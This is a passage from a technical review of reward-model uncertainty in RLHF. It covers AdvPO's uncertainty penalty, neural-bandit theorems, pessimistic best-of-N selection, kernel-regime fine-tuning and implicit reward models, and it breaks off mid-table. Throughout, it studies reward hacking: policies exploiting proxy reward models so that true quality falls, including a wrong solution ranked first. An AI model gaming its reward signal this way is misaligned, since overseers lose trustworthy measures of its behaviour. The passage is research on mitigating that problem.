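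Under plain PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell on both datasets, and the last-layer uncertainty grew as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. With AdvPO, the uncertainty stayed stable and the gold reward stayed high. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which measures uncertainty by disagreement between the models, tracked the gap less well, particularly on TL;DR, and adding two more models did not help. A Gaussian process, another kernel method, did about as well as the last-layer formula on HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed. These comparisons matter because any quantity that grows as the policy drifts will show some correlation with the gap.

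A second set of experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. The experiments used 200 test prompts for HH and 100 for TL;DR.

| AdvPO's opponent | HH: wins–losses (%) | TL;DR: wins–losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
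| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Ensemble of small add-on (LoRA) reward models | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

The second row best isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because both methods use the reference responses. Across the two datasets, AdvPO won 126 of these comparisons and lost 89. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, though neither dataset's result is convincing on its own. The last row suggests that much of AdvPO's large margin over PPO on TL;DR came from the reference responses. The choice of checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which favours policies that exploit the proxy. For AdvPO, they also required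 that uncertainty not keep rising.

### Does the theorem explain the results?

Zhang and colleagues tuned b² in their experiments, choosing from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching the validation reward and the uncertainty. They did not use the theorem's probability 1 − δ. They defend the assumption of infinite width by citing Malladi and colleagues' success in applying the NTK to language models. The argument has several gaps even if we grant that assumption.

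AdvPO drops the constant because it is the same for every response. However, the constant only bounds the leftover error, which can differ between responses. If the constant is 0.5, the proxy can overrate one response by 0.5 and underrate another by 0.5 without violating the theorem. This gives the first response a false advantage of one point, which can change the policy a great deal if β is small.

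Extra width does not remove this problem. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the distance from w₀ to w\* shrinks as 1/√m in a network of width m, but the bound on the gradient grows as √m, so their product stays the same size. To get a regret term that shrinks with width, they also assume that the embedding's gradient changes little from one input to another, so that the leftover terms nearly cancel when the learner compares two options. AdvPO's theorem has no such assumption. Xu and colleagues' regret term is also proportional to the network's own error in predicting rewards, weighted by the inverse of the NTK matrix, so their guarantee is strong only where the network already predicts well.

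Zhu and colleagues build their matrix from differences between embeddings, whereas AdvPO builds its matrix from individual embeddings. Suppose annotators make 100 comparisons between answers that are all five units long, and each pair has one answer of quality 1 and one of quality 0. Their choices contain no information about the value of length. Yet AdvPO's formula, with b = 1, gives an uncertainty of 0.02 for one unit of length, because all 200 answers were long. AdvPO's proof relies on an inequality for problems in which each observation depends on a single feature vector. For pairwise choices, that inequality holds only if the matrix is built from differences.

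The ellipsoid argument requires features that do not depend on the annotators' choices, but AdvPO takes its embeddings from a network trained on those choices. In an extreme case, annotators choose at random in 100 comparisons, and the network learns a feature that equals +1 for every response that won and −1 for every response that lost. The gold reward does not depend on this feature, but the head gives it a large weight, and the formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.07 because the feature has magnitude 1 for all 200 responses. Zhang and colleagues limited this kind of memorization by keeping the reward model with the lowest validation loss. They also argue that embeddings are general because they come from pretraining on vast amounts of text, and they cite studies in which retraining only the last layer made a network more robust. This would be a good defence if the embeddings had stayed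 fixed after pretraining, but they trained the whole network on the preference data.

The leftover also biases the fitted head, because annotators respond to the whole gold reward. Xu and colleagues attribute this bias to representation learning and include a correction for it in their confidence bound. AdvPO's proof has no such correction.

Two responses with the same embedding get the same score and the same uncertainty, even if one is much better. Suppose one answer cites a real source and the other an invented one, their gold rewards are 1 and −1, and their embeddings are identical. Whatever score the reward model gives them, it is wrong by at least 1 for one of the two. If the preference data contained many similar embeddings, the formula would still give almost no uncertainty. The theorem remains true in this case only because its constant must be at least 1. The constant therefore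 covers everything people value that the embedding leaves out, and dropping it hides the errors those omissions cause.

The exponential tilt multiplies the probabilities of the answer with a real citation and the answer with an invented one by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged from the reference policy. Suppose 90% of such answers in the preference data cited real sources, and the reward model learned a score near their average gold reward of 0.8. If only 10% of the policy's answers of this type cite real sources, their average gold reward is −0.8, and optimization does harm by making them more common.

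A positive definite NTK does not rule this out, because the NTK depends on gradients throughout the network. In Xu and colleagues' setup, every input starts with the same embedding, a vector of zeros, even though the NTK matrix is positive definite. Real embeddings seldom match exactly because they have thousands of entries, but embeddings that nearly match have nearly the same effect, since the formula varies smoothly. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding intermediate layers to the estimate, which would help wherever the two answers still differ at an earlier layer.

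### How wide the network must be

The neural-bandit theorems that AdvPO draws on include explicit width requirements. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) presents NeuralUCB, an algorithm that chooses among K options in each of T rounds, using the network's gradients as features. Its regret grows as d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d̃ measures how many directions the NTK effectively has on the TK options.

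The theorem assumes only that rewards are bounded, not that they are linear. This is enough because the list of options is finite. If the NTK matrix H on those options is invertible, some setting of the linearized network reproduces all TK rewards exactly, whatever they are. But the regret bound depends on √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where h is the list of rewards, and this quantity is large if the rewards vary in directions where H has small eigenvalues. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that in the worst case the bound becomes vacuous because it grows at least linearly in T.

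*Neural Dueling Bandits* extends the approach to preferences. Its main theorem bounds the error in the difference between two scores by a kernel uncertainty plus a term that shrinks as m^(−1/6), where m is the network's width. Ignoring logarithms, cutting that term to a tenth takes a network a million times wider. The paper presents the theorem as a guarantee for RLHF reward models, but the bound covers only the options available in the T rounds, and a policy under optimization generates responses outside that set.

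The slow rate explains why these proofs need enormous widths. The linearization error is of order m^(−1/6) × T^(4/3). It must be at most 1/T in each round for its total over T rounds to stay bounded, which requires m to be at least T¹⁴. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reduces this to T⁶. It uses only last-layer features to measure uncertainty, and it proves that the head's weights stay bounded even though logistic regression has no closed-form solution. The paper compares the requirements as follows, omitting constants and logarithms.

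| Theorem | Feedback | Features | Width needed | Width for T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Scores | All gradients | T⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| Xu and colleagues | Scores | Last layer | T³ | 10⁶ |
| *Neural Dueling Bandits* | Preferences | All gradients | T¹⁴ | 10²⁸ |
| Oh and colleagues | Preferences | Last layer | T⁶ | 10¹² |

LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096, which is enough for only 16 observations even under the mildest condition in the table, T³. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a narrower network might still behave almost linearly, though the theorems don't guarantee it.

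The algorithms work at ordinary widths. Xu and colleagues ran theirs for 15,000 rounds with a width of 2,000, whereas T³ would be about 3.4 trillion, and it beat a linear method and NeuralUCB on three datasets. *Neural Dueling Bandits* reports lower regret than linear methods on two synthetic reward functions, using networks of width 50. But those networks were free to learn features, and the algorithm recomputed its gradients during training, while the theorem uses the gradients at initialization. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version of NeuralUCB that keeps the initial gradients throughout. It has a comparable regret bound, but they expect it to do worse in practice because a fixed NTK does not capture everything a neural network can represent. If they are right, the theorem does not explain why the version people would use performs better.

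### Pessimism without the kernel

Several later methods keep AdvPO's pessimism but obtain it by other means. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give low scores to a policy optimized for high scores, while still fitting the preference data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and derives a pessimistic score from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of error bars from the errors on held-out data. Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the network, but its standard guarantee covers only new data that resemble the held-out data, and optimization moves the policy's outputs away from that data. The paper leaves broader tests during policy optimization to future work.

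Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They freeze the reward model and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce its hidden state at an intermediate layer on typical responses. On an unfamiliar response the predictor should make a larger error, so they select the response with the highest value of

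r̂(x, y) − λ × ‖ predicted hidden state − actual hidden state ‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The predictor computes its output from the text by a separate route, so the penalty can differ between two responses even if their hidden states coincide. But it measures novelty, and it does not bound the error in the reward.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write the responses and a small OpenAssistant reward model to score them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

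| Test set | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two test sets, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model. Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out responses that don't follow it. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000; it lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A predictor that reproduced the hidden states more accurately was worse at detecting unusual responses, because it reproduced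 their hidden states too.

The accompanying theorem models each response as a random Gaussian vector. The gold reward is linear and depends only on features in a subspace V. The proxy agrees with it on V but also gives weight to irrelevant features outside V. Let ρ be the standard deviation of this irrelevant part divided by that of the gold reward. The gold reward of the response that best-of-N picks then averages 1/√(1 + ρ²) times that of the best candidate. For ρ = 1 that is 71%, so with N = 512 the chosen response is about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean gold reward, while the best candidate is about 3.0 above it. If the penalty approximates a response's distance from V and is strong enough, the gap between the two rewards stays below a constant as N grows. The best candidate's reward grows as √(2 log N), so the fraction approaches 100%.

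Yu and colleagues say that this is not a realistic model of language. It also does not reproduce the pattern in their experiments. In the model, the gold reward of the chosen response keeps rising with N even without the penalty, whereas in the experiments accuracy on GSM8K fell. The proof treats relevant and irrelevant features as independent across responses, although length and quality are often correlated. It also assumes that the predictor's training responses lie entirely within V. In the experiments, those responses came from the same model that wrote the candidates, so the predictor would have been trained on any irrelevant feature common in that model's output.

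The theorem also concerns a different penalty, in which the predictor learns to imitate a network with random weights. When Yu and colleagues tested that version on GSM8K, its accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% with a penalty weight of 0.8, compared with 81.0% when the predictor imitated the reward model's learned features.

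## Does training a reward model stay in the kernel regime?

Training a reward model in the usual way probably doesn't stay in the kernel regime, although the evidence is indirect. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model can stay close to the kernel regime if the model can almost do the new task before training starts. A reward model with a new head can't predict preferences at the start, and annotators' choices are too noisy for even a perfect reward model to predict them all. Reward models generalise in some of the ways that frozen-feature theory predicts, but a network that learned its features could do the same.

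### Early evidence from classification tasks

In 2022, Malladi and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression on 14 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether one sentence implies another. They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words. For each task they drew five small training sets, with 16 or 64 examples per class. They fine-tuned the model on each set and, separately, fitted a kernel regression to the same examples using the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights.

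Each input included a prompt with a blank. A film review, for example, ended with "It was" and a blank, and the network's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank were its two outputs. The prompt turns the task into the kind of problem the network was pretrained on, so it needs no new head.

The team checked three things:

- whether the kernel method reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance
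- whether a linearized network achieved at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning did (they built this network by putting the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights)
- whether the entries of the NTK changed by less than twice their original size, on average, during training

The kernel method consistently passed the first check on 12 tasks, and it passed all three checks on 8. The thresholds are generous, and Malladi and colleagues ask readers to look at the underlying numbers. The table gives accuracy (%) for four tasks with 64 examples per class.

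| Task | Before training | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain that linearization keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |

Training with plain gradient descent changed the entries of the NTK by 66% on average, even when the task was sorting film reviews into two classes. When the task was classifying questions by type, the entries changed almost tenfold.

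Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to the prompts. For classifying questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, which gives little indication of the task. For judging whether one sentence implies another, the prompt put "Maybe" between the two sentences, which is often ungrammatical.

Their theorem gives a reason the prompt should matter. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The size of this derivative is called the output error, and for a comparison between two responses it is 1 − σ(gap). If the output error on every example goes to zero as the network gets wider, then fine-tuning satisfies both conditions of the kernel regime in the limit of infinite width. In that case the network already gives nearly the right answers, so tiny changes to the weights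 are enough and the features barely change.

RoBERTa-base is far from this limit. Malladi and colleagues measured its output error on nine two-class tasks before training it on them, and found averages between 0.26 and 0.56, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. They repeated the measurement on RoBERTa-large, which is wider but also deeper. The error fell on four tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. The theorem may describe the right mechanism, but it doesn't explain why a network of this size behaved almost linearly on eight tasks.

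The choice of optimizer adds a complication. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Early in training, Adam roughly follows the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. Malladi and colleagues show that lazy training of this kind follows the kernel

K(z, z′) = ∇f(z) · sign(∇f(z′))

and not the NTK. They also cite a proof that, with large batches, no kernel describes Adam later in training. So even if a reward model's features barely moved under Adam, the NTK in the published guarantees would not be the kernel that governed its training.

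### The problem of the new head

Malladi and colleagues point out that a task cannot meet their condition if the network starts with a randomly initialised head. A random head's output contains no information about the task, so the output error does not vanish however wide the pretrained network is. Reward models normally start with such a head. If the head's weights start at zero, every response scores zero, so the gap between any two responses is zero and the output error is 0.5 on every comparison.

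Label noise is a second obstacle, which would remain even with a perfect head. Suppose the gold reward implies that annotators prefer one response to another 75% of the time. A reward model with exactly the right reward gap has an output error of 0.25 when the annotator makes the likely choice and 0.75 otherwise, so its average error is 0.375. The theorem requires the error to vanish on every example, which is possible only if the text of the two responses determines the annotator's choice. Text comes close to determining sentiment labels, but not preferences between two decent answers.

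The condition is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training. Chizat and colleagues show that a network can also be lazy because its output scale is large, even if it has learned nothing about its task. The new head therefore removes one argument that reward-model training is lazy, but the training may still be lazy.

### Does fitting the head first help?

Developers could freeze the pretrained network, fit the head to the comparisons, and then train all the weights. This lowers the output error before the features change. Malladi and colleagues trained the head first in every experiment that used a new one. They expected this to favour the kernel regime, because lazy training ends close to where it starts.

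It did not make the kernel match fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy (%) for the two starting points with 512 examples per class, the largest training sets tested.

| Task | Prompt: fine-tuned | Prompt: kernel | Fitted head: fine-tuned | Fitted head: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 81.9 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
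| Does one sentence imply another? (two classes) | 76.3 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (three classes) | 78.4 | 67.4 | 77.8 | 57.6 |
| Question type | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

On most of these tasks, fine-tuning works almost as well with a fitted head as with a prompt, while the kernel does much worse. Question types are the exception, perhaps because the colon was such a poor prompt. If training from a fitted head were lazy, a kernel method using the gradients at that point should have done about as well. Differences in regularization could explain a gap of a point or two, but hardly one of 15 or 20 points.

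Fitting the head doesn't stop the features from changing, because the gradient on the layers below is proportional to the output error multiplied by the head's weights. If two responses differ by one unit in a single feature, the reward gap equals the head's weight v on that feature, and the gradient is proportional to v × (1 − σ(v)). This is zero at v = 0, so a head that starts at zero leaves the features unchanged on the first step. It rises to 0.27 at v = 1 and falls back to 0.14 at v = 3. Fitting the head reduces the error but increases v, and for a moderately confident head the net effect is a larger gradient.

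With many comparisons, the pushes on the features can cancel. Once the head fits as well as it can, the signed errors average to zero when weighted by any entry of the embedding. They may not average to zero when weighted by other properties of the text that the lower layers could compute. If the pretrained embedding expresses everything that annotators respond to, only noise is left and nothing moves the features systematically. Otherwise, the features start to move in whatever direction explains the choices that the head could not fit.

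Features can also stay still for an undesirable reason, which is that the head has memorised the data. With fewer comparisons than embedding entries, a head can usually fit every choice, including the noisy ones. The output error then becomes tiny, so the lower layers get almost no signal. This doesn't happen at the scale of real preference datasets, because a head with, say, 4,096 weights can't memorise 100,000 noisy comparisons.

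### Newer results on linearized fine-tuning

Later work offers a way to make fine-tuning lazier on purpose. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which charges for distance from the pretrained weights θ₀. Developers would apply it while training the reward model, unlike the KL penalty on the policy. For gradient descent on a squared loss, they prove that after training time t

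‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE × (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where L bounds how quickly the outputs change with the weights, and E is the length of the vector that lists the initial error on each training example. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes t, so the bound grows for as long as training lasts. With the penalty, it never exceeds 2LE/λ.

They then bound the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linearization by

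2L²E × (4L′E/λ + 1) × ( t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ )

where L′ bounds how quickly the gradients change. This bound still grows with t, so it is useful only for short training runs. It also depends heavily on E, which a new head makes large. If every example starts with an error of 0.5, then E is 2.8 for 32 examples and 158 for 100,000.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small add-on matrices. They used cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam, neither of which the theorem covers.

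| Penalty λ | Film reviews: distance from linearization | Film reviews: accuracy (%) | Grammar judgements: distance from linearization | Grammar judgements: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | 91.6 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 93.0 | 1.32 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 91.2 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| 50 | 1.71 | 89.3 | 1.06 | 74.6 |

A penalty of λ = 10 brought both networks closer to their linearizations with little loss of accuracy, but a mild penalty moved the film-review network further from its linearization. Even λ = 50, which reduced accuracy, left much of the nonlinearity. The KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned and linearized film-review networks was 0.32, about the divergence between a prediction of 90% and one of 53%.

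A result from larger, more recent models looks much more favourable to the kernel regime. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the NTK to pick helpful training data, so they tracked how it changed while Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned a financial sentiment task with LoRA. The kernel changed in size but hardly in direction. The cosine similarity between the current and initial kernels, each treated as one long vector, stayed above 0.99. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has.

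A change in size alone would do little harm to the fixed-feature guarantees. If every feature doubles, the data matrix M grows fourfold and the uncertainty √(eᵀM⁻¹e) stays the same. Such a change may also reconcile this result with Malladi and colleagues' measurements, since multiplying a whole kernel by 1.66 changes each entry by 66% but leaves the cosine similarity at 1.

But a cosine similarity of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that training follows the initial kernel to within an error bound, which at 0.99 is 14% of the largest change that the initial kernel could produce. The evidence is even weaker for comparisons, because a large component shared by all the responses can make the cosine high even though the Bradley–Terry loss cancels that component.

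Suppose a reward model scores four answers: one correct and short, one correct and long, one wrong and short, and one wrong and long. Before training, the kernel is 101 for two answers that agree in correctness and 99 for two that do not. After training, it is 101 for two answers that agree in length and 99 for two that do not. The cosine similarity between these kernels is 0.9999, even though the network now groups answers by length instead of correctness. Under the initial kernel, a training step on a preference for the correct short answer over the wrong short one also raises the score of the correct long answer and lowers that of the wrong long one. Under the final kernel, the same step changes none of the four scores. The cosine similarity is high because both kernels share a value of 100, and subtracting it first would give a similarity of zero.

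*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that the NTK of a pretrained transformer stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. The proof does not require Malladi and colleagues' condition that the output error vanish. For embeddings of dimension d, the linearization error shrinks as 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. With N training examples and early stopping, the average squared error of the fine-tuned network shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The framework also covers networks to which developers add new structure before fine-tuning.

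This would support kernel-regime guarantees if the theorem's assumptions fitted real models. The theorem assumes that attention scores are divided by the dimension, instead of its square root as is common, and it requires a learning rate that shrinks as 1/d. It also assumes realizability again, meaning that the kernel can express the function the network still has to learn. The most doubtful assumption is that pretraining did not teach the network any features either. This follows from the limit that Sun and Raskutti study, in which the architecture determines the kernel regardless of the training data. Malladi and colleagues regard that as untrue of large language models.

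| Study | Network | Loss or task | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, all weights | Classification, 16 to 512 examples per class | 1,024 or 4,096 steps for two classes with 16 or 64 examples each |
| Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, theorems | Networks that are smooth near the pretrained weights | Squared loss | Gradient descent; the bound loosens with time |
| Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, penalty experiments | RoBERTa-base with LoRA | Cross-entropy | One snapshot during training |
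| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA | Instruction tuning on financial sentiment | Tracked during fine-tuning |
| Sun and Raskutti | Very wide transformers without positional encoding | Squared loss | Gradient descent with early stopping |

None of these results comes from a network trained on comparisons. The loss is a minor difference, since the Bradley–Terry loss is ordinary two-class cross-entropy applied to a score gap. The noisier labels and the new head matter more. Training with LoRA does not settle whether a reward model stays in the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning is lazy, then LoRA of sufficient rank follows nearly the same kernel, but their result does not cover cases where full fine-tuning is not lazy.

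### Explicit and implicit reward models

The most direct evidence on reward models comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compare the usual kind, which they call explicit, with a kind that has no separate head. Any language model π defines an implicit reward model through the probabilities it gives to responses:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

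Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy by fitting this reward to comparisons. An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss. Earlier studies found that the implicit model usually ranks unseen responses less accurately, and Razin and colleagues investigated why.

Their theory freezes the network's hidden representations and lets only the last layer learn. For an explicit reward model, a step of size η on one comparison then changes the score of any other prompt and response z by

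Δr(z) = η × (1 − σ(gap)) × φ(z) · [ φ(z⁺) − φ(z⁻) ]

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses with their prompt. This is the NTK update with only the embedding part of the kernel. The particular words in z matter only through its embedding, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain almost as much as the original.

An implicit reward model has no such protection, because its score depends on the probability of each token. Suppose a model gives one-word replies to a question, with probability 0.5 for "yes", 0.4 for "sure" and 0.1 for "no". Training on a preference for "yes" over "no" raises the last layer's output for "yes" by one unit, lowers it for "no" by one unit, and doesn't change it for "sure". Because the probabilities have to sum to one, the log-probability of "yes" rises by 0.6 units, that of "no" falls by 1.4, and that of "sure" falls by 0.4, even though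 "sure" means the same as "yes".

Every reply absent from training loses the same 0.4 units, so the model learns nothing about how to rank these replies. Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token responses with frozen representations. The implicit and explicit models both fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. The maximum-margin separator is the head that separates the training responses by the widest margin in the pretrained embedding, and the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that this separator ranks correctly.

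For longer responses, the update to an implicit reward model sums over every pair of token positions in the two texts. Each pair contributes the similarity of its hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, and tends to be negative when they differ but each could plausibly replace the other, as synonyms often can.

### Testing the prediction with all weights trained

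Razin and colleagues tested the theory without its main assumption by training every weight. In a controlled experiment, they trained four small language models for 50 epochs on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies expressed agreement, in wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected replies expressed disagreement. They then tested the models on new wordings such as "My response would be certainly".

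| Replies | Prompts | Explicit: accuracy | Implicit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit models did far worse than chance on the paraphrases: they had learned to prefer disagreement whenever the wording was new.

The team then trained six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used either 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback (general chat responses) or 1,000 from RewardMATH (mathematical solutions). The table gives average accuracy (%) over the six models and three random seeds.

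| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations of them | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New solutions from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones whenever the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar, as the theory predicts. On paraphrased chat responses, the explicit model beat its implicit counterpart in every run. When the subject changed, the implicit models often did better. The theory doesn't predict any particular advantage for the explicit models in that case, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason the implicit ones often did better to future work.

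### Why the match does not show lazy training

The theory's correct prediction depends mainly on how each model computes its score, so it doesn't show that the hidden representations stayed nearly frozen, as the theory assumes. An explicit reward model processes the whole response before scoring it, whether or not its features change. For example, if training created a completely new feature for agreement, and both "yes" and "certainly" activated it, the explicit model would still rank every paraphrase correctly.

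The paraphrase test is also too easy to show which regime a reward model is in. Razin and colleagues computed the maximum-margin separator from the original language models' embeddings, before any preference training. It ranked 100% of the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others. Because the pretrained embeddings already separated agreement from disagreement, a reward model would pass whether its features stayed fixed or moved moderately in any direction that preserved that separation. A task that can't be solved from the pretrained embedding would distinguish the regimes better.

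Razin and colleagues note that letting the representations change adds terms to the update that depend on the architecture and are harder to interpret. They infer from experiments that these terms do not counteract the mechanism they identified, which is a weaker claim than saying the terms are small.

The training details suggest that the terms were not small. On the chat data, the average training loss fell below 0.04. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses must have been at least 3.2. Training ran for about 313 steps (five passes through 2,000 comparisons in batches of 32) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Adam normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so no head weight moved much further than 0.0003.

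For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose embedding has 4,096 entries, those movements together could widen a gap by at most about 1.3 times the average difference between the entries of the two embeddings. To reach 3.2 through the head alone, the preferred and rejected embeddings would have to differ by about 2.5 in every entry, always in the favourable direction. That is implausible, so the lower layers probably produced much of the gap, and the embeddings probably changed. This rough estimate is evidence against the assumption of a frozen embedding, but not against the kernel regime in the broader sense, because tiny changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in the score.

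Removing the new head would not necessarily restore Malladi and colleagues' condition either. An implicit reward model keeps the pretrained output layer, but it starts as a copy of π₀. It therefore gives every response a reward of zero at first, and its output error is 0.5 on every comparison. An explicit generative reward model is a better candidate. It asks the language model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This resembles Malladi and colleagues' prompts, and a capable model may judge fairly well before any training. Razin and colleagues found that such models generalise to new wordings about as well as those with a linear head, with 66.6% accuracy on the paraphrased and translated chat responses. It is unknown whether they also train more lazily.

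### What a direct measurement would involve

None of these studies reports how much a reward model's NTK or embeddings changed during preference training. The measurement looks feasible. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed an empirical NTK on 32 examples in 33 to 245 seconds, although only for a small subset of a small model's weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues reduced the resources needed for 8-billion-parameter models by using only the LoRA gradients, which have about 0.5% as many entries as the full gradient, and compressing them with random projections.

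For a reward model, the kernel to track is the one between pairs of responses, which Kayal and colleagues call the dueling kernel. It removes the shared component that can hide a change. A second check would put the trained weights into the first-order expansion around the initial weights and compare the size and sign of the resulting score gaps with the real ones.

Both checks should include samples from a policy already trained against the reward model, as well as held-out comparisons. A reward model could stay close to its linearization on the comparisons and still depart from it on the responses that an optimised policy writes.

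## How does feature learning change what a reward model gets wrong?

Feature learning lets a network find structure that a fixed kernel would need far more data to find. It also makes the network rely on whichever feature best predicts the training labels, which in preference data may be response length. Which effect is larger depends on the data. Reward models with trainable features rank responses better than models with frozen ones, but on some unfamiliar data most of the advantage disappears. No published experiment seems to have measured the effect on reward hacking directly, by training the same reward model with and without feature learning and then optimising a policy against each.

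### One network, two regimes

Researchers can isolate the effect of feature learning by training the same network twice and changing only its output scale or the size of its initial weights. Chizat and colleagues did this with a two-layer network trained to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three hidden units. In two dimensions, both networks fitted the training data, but the hidden units turned towards the teacher's only in the network with small initial weights. In 100 dimensions, with 50 hidden units and 1,000 examples, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized network.

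Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly what changes between the regimes in a simple case. Their network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but each weight is a difference of squares, βᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and every aᵢ and bᵢ starts at α. If many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent with tiny steps on the squared error reaches one of the form

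βᵢ = 2α² sinh(sᵢ)

where the vector s is a weighted sum of the training inputs. For small values of s, sinh is almost a straight line, and for large values it grows exponentially. When α is large, a small s is enough to fit the data, so β is itself nearly a weighted sum of the training inputs. This is the kernel solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. When α is small, s has to be large, and the exponential makes its largest entries dominate. The network then approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which usually relies on few features.

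A single comparison with two features, quality and length, shows how this can help or hurt. Suppose the network must produce a reward gap of 1 between the two responses. In one dataset, the preferred response is 1 unit higher in quality and 0.5 units longer. In the other, it is 0.5 units higher in quality and 1 unit longer.

| Starting scale α | Mostly better: weights on (quality, length) | Mostly longer: weights on (quality, length) |
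|---|---|---|
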